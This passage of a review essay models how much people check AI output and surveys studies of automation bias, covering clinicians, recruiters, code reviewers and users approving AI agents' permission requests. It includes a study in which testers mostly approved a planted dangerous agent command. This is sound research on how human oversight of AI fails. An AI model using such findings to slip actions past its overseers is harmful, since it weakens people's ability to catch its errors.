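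$$\frac{\partial^2 p}{\partial s\,\partial p_a} = -\,\phi'(s)\,p_w$$

The minus sign means that extra checking helps more when the AI is worse, which is Toney and colleagues' Assumption 1 applied to checking. But effort can substitute for AI quality only to the extent that extra checking finds errors and the checker can fix them. If either *φ′(s)* or *p<sub>w</sub>* is zero, the expression is zero.

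This is a fact about the task. Whether the user actually checks more when the AI gets worse is a fact about behaviour, and the formula for *p* doesn't settle it. The two come together in the full effect of a change in AI accuracy:

$$\frac{dp}{dp_a} = 1 - \phi(s)\,p_w + (1-p_a)\,\phi'(s)\,p_w\,\frac{ds}{dp_a}$$

If the user never checked, success would fall one for one with the AI's accuracy. The term *φ(s)p<sub>w</sub>* is the protection from the checking the user already does, since the same effort also catches some of the new errors. The last term is the effect of any change in effort, which adds protection only if *ds/dp<sub>a</sub>* is negative, meaning the user checks more as accuracy falls.

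### How much checking is worthwhile

Suppose that *φ(s)* = 1 − *e*<sup>−*αs*</sup>, so that each unit of effort finds the same fraction of the errors still left. A higher *α* means a better checker. One unit of effort finds 86% of errors if *α* is 2 and 18% if it is 0.2.

Suppose also that a correct result is worth 100 points to the user, that *p<sub>w</sub>* is 0.8, that each unit of checking costs 4 points, and that repairs cost nothing. Detecting an error is then worth 80 points. The user should keep checking until the gain from a little more effort no longer covers its cost:

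$$80\,(1-p_a)\,\alpha e^{-\alpha s} = 4 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s^* = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\big[20\,\alpha\,(1-p_a)\big]\right\}$$

Effort can't be negative, so the user doesn't check at all if 20*α*(1 − *p<sub>a</sub>*) is below 1. The strong checker (*α* = 2) checks whenever the AI is wrong more than 2.5% of the time, while the weak checker (*α* = 0.2) checks only when it is wrong more than 25% of the time.

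Real checkers may be this weak. Huang and colleagues' figures for their one clinician imply an *α* of about 0.11 if one unit of effort is the longest recorded check. They offer this as an illustration, not an estimate for clinicians in general.

### When the AI's accuracy falls from 90% to 70%

| User | Checking effort | Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Share of added failures offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
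| Strong checker who adapts | 0.69, then 1.24 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 80% |
| Strong checker who doesn't notice the fall | 0.69 both times | 0.04 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Weak checker who adapts | 0, then 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 20% |
| User who never checks | 0 both times | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0% |

The AI makes 20 more errors per 100 tasks. The last column gives the share of these that checking stops from becoming failures.

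The strong checker who adapts still ends up with twice as many failures as before, because they detect 20 more errors per 100 tasks but can repair only 16 of those 20. The 80% in the table is therefore just the repair rate. Yin and colleagues use an almost identical model in which people correct every error they detect. Under that assumption, effort would fully offset the fall, and this user's failure rate would stay at 2%.

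The strong checker who doesn't notice the fall keeps most of the protection, because with their usual effort they still detect 75% of errors and repair 80% of those. So evidence that people fail to check more when an AI gets worse doesn't show that their checking is useless. In this case, failing to check more leads to four extra failures per 100 tasks. Noticing part of the change helps a good deal. If this checker thought the error rate had risen from 10% to 20%, when it had risen to 30%, 9% of tasks would fail.

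The weak checker does worse because they start checking too late. While the AI's error rate rises from 10% to 25%, checking isn't worth their effort, so all 15 extra errors per 100 tasks get through. Once they start checking, only one of the next five errors becomes a failure, the same proportion as for the strong checker.

Before the fall, an employer couldn't tell the weak checker from the user who never checks, since neither checks and both fail 10% of the time. But they need different help. Suppose that after the fall the employer made everyone spend one unit of effort checking each task. If the user who never checks has the strong checker's ability, their failure rate would drop from 30% to about 9%. The weak checker's would drop only from 26% to 25.6%.

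Both of these users would now do better without the AI, since they fail only 20% of the time alone. The model excludes this option by assuming they always delegate. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) instead analyzes whether the person, the AI or the two together should decide, and shows that the answer depends on both the AI's capability and how much its information overlaps with the person's.

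### Why a better AI leads to less checking

For a user who adapts and does some checking, the share of tasks with an undetected error is

$$(1-p_a)\,e^{-\alpha s^*} = \frac{4}{80\,\alpha}$$

The number of undetected errors no longer depends on the AI's accuracy. The strong checker leaves 2.5 per 100 tasks whether the AI makes 10 errors or 30. This protects against a decline in the AI's accuracy, but it also removes part of the benefit of an improvement. If accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, the strong checker's failure rate falls from 8% to 4%. It would have fallen to 2.7% if the checker had kept checking as much as before.

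Drivers do something similar when they follow the car in front more closely because their own car has anti-lock brakes. The user gains overall by their own reckoning, because the saved effort is worth 2.2 points per task and the extra failures lose them 1.3.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) derives the same result from the mathematics of searching for hidden objects. In its example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes 10 minutes, and missing it loses 10 hours. A worker who knows the AI's error rate lets an error through in about 0.85% of drafts, as long as the AI's own error rate is above that level. A better AI makes the work faster but no more accurate until its error rate falls below 0.85% and the worker stops checking.

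The exact result depends on the shape of the detection curve and assumes that people decide in advance how long to check. Lijo found that if they stop at the first error instead, slightly more errors get through as the AI improves, rising from 0.60% of drafts when the AI is wrong 30% of the time to 0.84% when it is wrong 2% of the time.

Underestimating the AI's error rate does more damage than overestimating it. In Lijo's example, a worker who thinks the AI makes a tenth as many errors as it does appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but loses more than 33 minutes overall once someone has to deal with the missed errors. A worker who thinks the AI makes ten times as many errors as it does loses only about seven minutes.

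When people overestimate an AI, improving it can make results worse. Suppose an upgrade cuts the AI's error rate from 10% to 8%, but the strong checker believes it has fallen to 2%. They stop checking, and their failure rate doubles from 4% to 8%. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model workers who divide limited effort among projects. They also find that when workers overestimate the AI, a more capable system can reduce what they and the AI achieve together. When workers underestimate it, improvements still help, but more slowly.

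Lijo tested part of the theory on an AI reviewer, which allowed exact control of the error rate but provides little evidence about people. The reviewer, a Claude model, could look up company figures to check short financial briefs. Its instructions set a penalty for each lookup and each missed error. When 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure and Lijo told the reviewer so, none of the 40 briefs went out with an error. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 cases, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. Warning the reviewer that the 3% figure was unverified made little difference.

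But when the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer nearly always checked every figure or none, switching somewhere between error rates of 2% and 5%. The formula predicts a gradual change in effort instead. If people behave like this reviewer, a small change in an AI's accuracy could have no effect on checking or a very large one.

### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out fatigue, but the strong checker has to work 79% harder after the AI gets worse and may not have the time or energy. Someone who notices that the AI has got worse but can't work harder ends up with the same 12% failure rate as someone who doesn't notice. If the extra work tired the strong checker enough to halve *α*, their failure rate would be 10% instead of 8%.

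Repairs take no effort in the model either. If each repair subtracted 20 points, the weak checker wouldn't check at all, even with the AI wrong 30% of the time.

The calculation also assumes no false alarms. If the strong checker rejected 10% of the AI's correct answers and redid them with 80% accuracy, this would add 1.8 failures per 100 tasks with the better AI and 1.4 with the worse one. The detection rate may also depend on the AI's accuracy, since people miss fewer errors when errors are common. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found this low-prevalence effect among people labelling data in a field experiment. A worse AI might therefore make its users better at spotting errors, which would support the hopeful view.

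More importantly, the model treats all errors as equally visible. If the 20 new errors per 100 tasks all came from evidence that also misleads the user, the strong checker would miss all of them, and the failure rate would rise from 4% to 24%. Extra checking would be no more useful than before, so even a perfectly alert user would have no reason to do more of it. Assumption 1 would then fail because of the kind of error, regardless of the user's psychology.

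Finally, *α* stays the same over time in this calculation, although people who stop checking may lose the ability to check well. If the AI were right 98% of the time, the strong checker would stop checking. If their *α* then fell to 0.2 from lack of practice and the AI's accuracy dropped to 70%, their failure rate would be 26% instead of 8%.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models this loss for an organization that uses both staff and an automated checker. Human skill is worth less while the automated checker works well, so the organization pays for less practice. In the paper's example, the best automated checker raises detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while it works. When it first fails, staff who have relied on it detect 21.5% of errors, compared with 75% for staff who had a less informative checker. The organization foresees the loss of skill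 and accepts it to save money, so the result doesn't depend on complacency.

Gan and Gan also report a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterward. They note that the study can't separate lost skill from changes in effort or in the patients.

### What evidence has to settle

The hopeful view and the complacency view disagree mainly about *ds/dp<sub>a</sub>*. An experiment can measure it by making an AI less accurate and recording how much people check. The experiment also needs to record how accurate people think the AI is, to separate those who haven't noticed the change from those who have but don't think more checking is worthwhile.

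Researchers need to measure more than effort, because extra effort protects people only if it exposes more errors. Agarwal and colleagues found that showing people an AI's predictions reduced the share of statements for which they consulted outside sources from about 69% to 63%, but estimated that the quality of people's own judgements hardly changed. Researchers also have to measure how many errors people detect at the effort they actually make, and how many of those they repair. These should be errors that real AI systems make, including those in the user's own blind spots.

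The expression 4/(80*α*) also suggests three changes that might strengthen checking. A user who already checks would leave half as many undetected errors if *α* doubled, if the cost of effort halved, or if a correct result were worth twice as much to them. How much a correct result is worth depends on who bears the loss from an error. If it were worth ten times as much to the employer as to the user, the strong checker would still choose to leave 2.5 undetected errors per 100 tasks, while the employer would want only 0.25, even if it paid the full cost of the checking.

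## Do people check more when the AI gets worse?

In the calculation above, a strong checker who adapted to a worse AI prevented more of the added failures than one who didn't. Few researchers have made an AI less accurate during use to see whether real users adapt. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which different people used AIs of different quality, or in which the AI was wrong from the start.

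If people's results get worse along with the AI's, they may not have noticed the decline. They may also have noticed it but not checked more because the extra effort wasn't worth it to them, or checked more and still missed the new errors. Most studies can't distinguish between these explanations. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed research on people using AI systems that can invent information. Nearly all of the studies measured whether people relied on the AI's answers, but few measured whether people had become suspicious.

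### Doctors with a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, lowered an AI's accuracy during use. They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the AI's help, and told them that it had been 96% accurate in tests. Each participant heard four blocks of ten recordings. The AI was right about nine recordings in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

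Half of the physicians saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

The physicians' accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81.45% in the first block to 58.33% in the last. Harder recordings don't seem to explain this, because among the physicians who answered first, the accuracy of those first answers did not fall significantly. Average trust in the AI fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, which is still about neutral. Afterwards, only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed, while the other 30 did not, even though the AI had just been wrong ten times in a row.

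Most of these physicians clearly failed to notice the decline, but they still offset much of it. The AI's accuracy fell by 90 percentage points and theirs by 23, so they avoided about three quarters of the AI's added errors. In the last block, every recommendation was wrong and only two answers were possible, so their accuracy of 58% means they rejected 58% of the recommendations. They resemble the checker who doesn't notice the decline but is protected by their usual effort. They had to listen to every recording anyway, so they had their own opinion to compare with the AI's.

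From the second block onwards, though, the physicians were less accurate with the AI than without it. In the first block, when the AI was good, they were less accurate than the AI.

One possible reason so few physicians noticed the AI getting worse is that, in the procedure that Schlicker and colleagues describe, they never saw the correct diagnosis and could compare the AI only with their own judgement. A doctor who is right 80% of the time alone, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, would disagree with the AI on an average of 2.6 recordings in the first block and 4.4 in the second. But even if the AI were still 90% accurate, this doctor would disagree with it on four or more recordings in about a quarter of such blocks. A doctor who saw the correct answers would know that the AI had made four errors in the second block, and an AI that was still 90% accurate would make that many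 only about 1% of the time.

By the last block, the same doctor would disagree with the AI about eight recordings in ten, which is hard to miss. But the doctor can't tell from a disagreement alone who is wrong. The physicians who answered first became less confident in their first answers across the blocks, although those answers did not become less accurate. Their confidence also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led physicians to question themselves instead of the AI.

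This may also be why answering first did not help. It is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think before they see the AI's answer, and the researchers expected it to make physicians better at rejecting bad advice. But in the last block, where the AI was always wrong, the physicians who answered first ended up 52.08% accurate, close to guessing, compared with 64.58% for those who saw the recommendation first. Whenever physicians who had answered first switched to the AI's answer, they gave up a correct one. The groups differed by only 12.5 percentage points and had 24 people each, so this is weak evidence that answering first does harm.

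The AI in this trial declined much faster than most real systems would, and always in the same order. Only the last block had mismatched pictures, so the trial can't separate their effect from that of the AI's errors. Most people didn't notice the decline. Schlicker and colleagues measured accuracy, confidence and trust, but not effort, so the trial can't show whether those who did notice listened more carefully.

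### Outcomes that contradict the AI

Doctors might recognize a bad AI more easily if they saw what happened to their patients. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in two experiments with a total of 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were worthless because the drug worked no better in one group than in the other.

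| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Judged effectiveness for "high sensitivity" patients (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Judged effectiveness for "low sensitivity" patients (0 to 100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
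| Correct effectiveness | 50 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels when they chose whom to treat, and at the end they still believed that the drug worked better for the "high sensitivity" group. In the second experiment they also believed that a useless drug worked.

The feedback was fast but harder to interpret than it looks. In the first experiment, the physicians' own choices made the labels seem true. At the treatment rates in the table, about 65% of the "high sensitivity" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, only because more of the first group got the drug. To see that the labels were wrong, a physician had to compare recovery rates among the treated patients in each group. The average physician treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. With numbers that small, those rates would differ by 10 points or more about half the time by chance alone.

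That excuse is weaker in the second experiment, where 70% of patients recovered regardless of their label or what the physician did. Another excuse, from Vinas and colleagues, is that doctors learn to follow established classification systems unless they have a strong reason not to, and that these doctors knew nothing else about the disease. They may also have assumed that someone had validated the AI. Deferring to it at the start was probably reasonable, but someone who had kept track of the recoveries should have become less sure of both the labels and the drug.

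Physicians in the first experiment rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of five on average, which suggests they hadn't noticed the problem, rather than noticing it and following the AI anyway. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain this either, since the outcomes appeared on the screen without any extra work. However, the AI was equally bad throughout, so the experiments tested whether people can recognize a bad AI, which is not quite the same as whether they respond when an AI gets worse.

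### When people know how often the AI is wrong

Some experiments tell people how good the AI is, so they don't have to notice its errors themselves. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed, followed by a summary of the results. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the diagram correctly. The rules made it best to bid exactly what that chance was worth.

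| Errors in ten attempts | Average bid | Expected reward at that error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

People bid less for the tool after seeing five errors, but their bids fell by only six cents, from 27 to 21, while the expected reward fell by 20 cents. They undervalued the good tool far more than the bad one. They had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have doubted that these would work. But even if they expected their instructions to work only 60% of the time, which would explain the 27-cent bid, they should have bid 15 cents after seeing the errors.

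Anthis and colleagues also varied which diagrams the tool got wrong. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, not a significant difference. The researchers had expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more, since these are more surprising. If this result holds elsewhere, an AI that starts to fail at easy tasks won't necessarily alarm its users more than one that fails at hard tasks.

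Participants in this study couldn't correct a bad diagram, so a lower bid means they wanted to use the AI less, as in the research on algorithm aversion, not that they would check it more.

A field experiment on recruitment comes closer to measuring checking. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper, Dell'Acqua tested whether people work less when the AI is better. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick out the candidates who were good at mathematics. He knew the right answers because the applications came from a survey that had tested people's mathematical skills. He randomly gave recruiters either no AI or one that was right about 75%, 85% or almost 100% of the time, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. Accurate recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20. Recruiters learned whether they were right on the first 12 applications.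 The results below come from the other 32, on which they got no feedback.

| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Almost perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Recommendations followed | n/a | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 75% accurate AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% accurate one, and they followed the AI's recommendations less often. These figures adjust for differences between the recruiters, and they are the best evidence that people put in more effort when they know an AI is worse.

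The time recruiters took suggests that the worst AI made them work harder. This fits the results better than Dell'Acqua's description of recruiters with a better AI as "falling asleep at the wheel", because recruiters with the 85% accurate AI took about as long as those with no AI. So did those with the almost perfect AI, who could have accepted every recommendation without reading anything.

Recruiters with the worse AI may have worked harder without much success. The difference in correct decisions between them and the other recruiters was one percentage point, which could easily be chance. The gap was close to the usual threshold for significance only when Dell'Acqua also counted how confident recruiters were in each decision. Recruiters with the worse AI didn't open significantly more sections of each application either, so they seem to have spent longer looking at much the same information.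 Even so, *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a summary from Harvard Business School's AI Institute, calls the results "clear and striking" and says that these recruiters outperformed the others.

Still, people using the worse AI decided at least as well as those using the better one, even though their AI was 10 points less accurate. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that this is partly because recruiters using the better AI were less accurate than the AI itself. They were right 74% of the time, but would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted all its recommendations. Passive reliance would have been their best strategy, which is a reason not to treat all extra checking as a success.

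Collins also notes that the recruiters' instructions differed in more than the percentages. For example, recruiters were told that one AI had made "a few mistakes" and the other "some mistakes", so the wording might have caused the difference in effort. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would reappear if the experiment were repeated, but thinks the difference in time is more likely to.

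The extra effort also faded. Compared with recruiters who had no AI, those with the 75% accurate AI spent 12.5 seconds longer per application in the first half of the main task, but only 7.8 seconds longer in the second half. Their accuracy held up, so they may have become more efficient. No recruiter's AI changed during the experiment, and the whole job took about an hour. Recruiters who put in extra effort after a warning about a bad AI may not still be doing so days later.

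### Approving and interrupting AI agents

Records of real use cover much longer periods than experiments, though nobody controls the AI's quality in them. Most come from programming.

Programmers usually have someone review a change before they add it to shared software. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed changes written by AI agents over about seven months of 2025. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the share of changes they approved rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share they asked to have corrected halved from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same period in the same projects, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient in general.

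Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust does. They argue that reviewers who had good reason to trust the code would approve more of it but inspect it just as closely. This isn't very convincing, because reviewers often comment on problems, so they would write fewer comments if the code had fewer problems. The agents received updates during those months, and the study has no measure of code quality. People may have checked less because the AI got better, which would fit the hopeful view that people adjust their checking to the AI's quality, or because they got used to it.

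Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, supervise it differently from new ones. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

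Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, so fewer approvals don't always mean less checking. But someone who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing, so they need to interrupt less. Many interruptions also have little to do with errors. About a third supplied missing technical information or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

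Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People may have checked less because the agent had improved, or they may have checked just as carefully and found fewer failures to correct.

Anthropic has also tested what happens when an agent that has been behaving well suddenly asks to do something dangerous. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used the agent for programming tasks. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced one of the agent's permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

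The complacency view predicts this pattern, and the study is much larger than the cockpit experiments. But the testers worked in a test environment, where they had no project of their own to lose. People who got through 50 requests may also have been less careful from the start. Anthropic was using these results to justify replacing human approval with an automatic check. Because the study recorded only whether people approved the command, we can't tell whether they failed to read it or read it and missed the danger.

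In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. This figure alone proves little, since most of the requests are probably safe. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they can say no. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 software developers, found a similar split. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers stepped in mostly because the agent had misunderstood the task, not because an action was risky.

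A developer can therefore check an agent's code carefully but accept its actions passively. Developers who do this would have a good chance of noticing if the code got worse, but they might not notice if the agent began to run more dangerous commands.

### Feedback that is fast and clear

Most of the physicians who saw no correct diagnoses from the AI failed to notice that it was always wrong, while the recruiters who knew their AI's accuracy spent 50% longer on each application when that accuracy was low. The experiments by Jones and colleagues and by Shaw and Nave also suggest that feedback matters.

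None of this shows how much effect feedback has by itself. Shaw and Nave combined it with money. Dell'Acqua gave feedback to all of his recruiters, so nobody knows whether the ones with the worst AI would have worked harder with the instructions alone.

The experiments by Vinas and colleagues suggest that fast feedback isn't enough. Their physicians learned each of 60 outcomes within moments, but no single recovery could show that a label was wrong. Useful feedback has to show that a bad result came from the AI's error rather than from the user, the patient or bad luck. Programmers sometimes get such feedback within seconds, when a program that an agent wrote crashes. A doctor who accepts an AI's mistake about a heart murmur may not find out for years, and a user may not notice that an agent copied private data to the wrong place, because the program can still work perfectly.

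## When people look, how many errors do they catch?

To measure how often people who check an AI's answers catch its errors, researchers need to know which answers are wrong, so many plant the errors themselves. Their results vary widely. In one experiment, radiologists corrected fewer than half of an AI's wrong ratings, while in another, quiz players almost never gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Some of this gap is real, and some comes from how researchers count the errors caught.

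### Planted errors in medicine

In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a trial from Lahore, Pakistan, with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers put serious errors into three of the six suggestions.

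One of these cases appears in Bihorac (2026), *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*. A woman had drooping eyelids, weakness that got worse during the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The AI suggested ALS instead and cited a muscle test that was not in the case notes. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the planted errors as subtle but identifiable by trained doctors.

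The doctors given flawed suggestions averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given accurate ones. They put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

These averages understate the harm from a wrong suggestion, because the first group also had three sound ones. If both groups did equally well on the cases with sound advice, the first group put the right diagnosis first in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors. NEJM Clinician, which summarizes medical research, reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the others did as well as the doctors with accurate advice, those who read the flawed suggestions were right about half the time. This rough estimate is closer to a detection rate than the published averages are.

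The doctors in the trial had all taken a course on evaluating an AI's output, but they still missed errors they could have caught by checking the case notes. Because every doctor took the course, the trial can't show whether it helped.

Radiologists did even worse in an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez (2026) describes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI in diagnosis. In the experiment, 27 radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious mammograms looked. They saw suggested ratings that they thought came from a new AI but that the researchers had prepared. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

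| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The last column counts only errors that radiologists both noticed and corrected. They may have noticed more, because a radiologist who realized that the suggested category was wrong still had to choose the right one from several. The table also compares ratings after wrong suggestions with ratings after correct ones, not with unaided ratings, so it doesn't show how many of these mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged without a suggestion.

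Jabbour and colleagues did measure unaided accuracy, in a 2023 study of 457 American clinicians who judged cases of acute respiratory failure. Bihorac reports that the clinicians' accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below that baseline when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI. Showing them which parts of the X-ray the model had used recovered little of the loss. The 11.3-point drop is much smaller than the 37 to 60 points in the mammogram experiment, partly because it was measured from unaided accuracy rather than from accuracy with correct AI advice.

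Doctors can also miss a problem because the AI failed to mark it. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers typically found 71% when they worked alone but only 39% with the AI. Most readers could find these cancers unaided, so lack of skill can't explain the difference. The study was small and included an unusually large number of AI errors, but few studies have measured errors of omission.

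### Why some studies report much lower rates

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues report an "automation bias rate" of only 7% among 28 pathology specialists. The specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. A common DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as right if it was on the correct side of 25%. The 7% is the share of assisted readings, 38 of 560, in which a specialist who had been right alone followed the AI to a wrong answer.

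The specialists must have caught less than 93% of the AI's errors, and more than 7% of those errors must have misled someone. The 560 readings also include those in which the AI was right and those in which the specialist had already been wrong.

In another 29 readings, the AI led a specialist from a wrong answer to a right one. Judged by the 25% line, following the AI did slightly more harm than good, although it reduced the average error in the estimates from about 14 percentage points to 12. The AI may not have caused all 38 harmful changes, because people often give different estimates when they look at the same image twice. The specialists did not repeat the task without the AI, so the results don't show how often this happens.

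Rosbach and colleagues also tested time pressure by giving specialists a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The specialists made 19 harmful changes with the countdown and 19 without it. The average error in these cases was larger with the countdown, at 28 percentage points compared with 19, but with so few cases and such varied errors this could easily be chance. There is better evidence that the specialists relied more on the AI under time pressure, when they moved an average of 54% of the way towards its estimate, compared with 48% without the countdown.

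A similar problem affects the comparison in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). The study tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, right or wrong at random, from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier trials with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%.

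The AI's advice was correct in about half of those trials. When it was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

Even these figures leave out people who had made the same mistake as the AI before they saw its advice. There were only two possible answers, so when the AI was wrong, it agreed with anyone who had started with the wrong answer. In the practice trials, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public only 52%, barely better than guessing. If their first answers in the main trials were about as accurate, the cadets would have ended up wrong in roughly 31% of the cases with wrong advice, and the public in about 66%. The cadets would then have avoided about 69% of the AI's errors, which is good but much less impressive than one would expect from the 3.9% figure.

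Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This is not good evidence that under-reliance was the bigger problem, because the 45% counts everyone who received correct advice and didn't change their answer. Only about half of the trials had correct advice, so people kept their first answer in roughly nine out of ten of those trials, and many of them must have been right already.

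*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence from two quiz tournaments for 23 experienced players. For some questions, each team agreed on an answer, saw two AIs' answers, explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. When the team's first answer was right, the team switched to a wrong one 1.7% of the time. When the first answer was wrong and an AI offered the right one, the team failed to adopt it 3.9% of the time.

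Both rates are low, and under-reliance was the more common failure. But in most of the cases behind the 1.7%, at least one AI agreed with the team's correct answer, so the team had little reason to change it. When neither AI agreed, teams gave up a correct answer in eight of 62 cases, or 12.9%. The missed opportunities were concentrated in a few difficult cases. When one AI had the right answer but the other supported the team's wrong one, the team kept its wrong answer in 20 of 31 cases.

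| Group | Published rate of switching to a wrong answer | Rate when the AI contradicted a right answer or gave wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets | 3.9% of easier trials with AI advice | 8.3% |
| Members of the public | 9.0% of easier trials with AI advice | 18.2% |
| Quiz teams | 1.7% of questions first answered correctly | 12.9% |

The quiz teams' final answers were still right 82% of the time, compared with 43% for their first answers and 59% for a randomly chosen AI. This is complementarity, in which a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. Gor and colleagues had made it more likely by choosing questions that exposed different weaknesses in people and AIs.

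Doctors don't always do much better with AI help, even when the AI is very good. In a trial of 50 doctors that Sánchez describes, those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult written cases, and those who couldn't scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so warning these doctors to be more sceptical of AI could have made their results worse.

### What explains the remaining differences

Expertise matters. The very experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the inexperienced ones, and pathology specialists with more years of practice relied less on the AI. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) found that second-year medical students could not reliably tell whether an AI's influence was helping or harming them.

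But experts may be too confident in their own mistakes. Among the nine quiz teams, some of the strongest tended to reject good advice, while some of the weakest tended to accept bad advice. When a team was confident in a wrong answer and one of the AIs supported it, the team ignored the other AI's correct answer in 17 of 21 cases. Expertise therefore protects people best when they know the answer or can work it out, and it may do little against errors they share with the AI.

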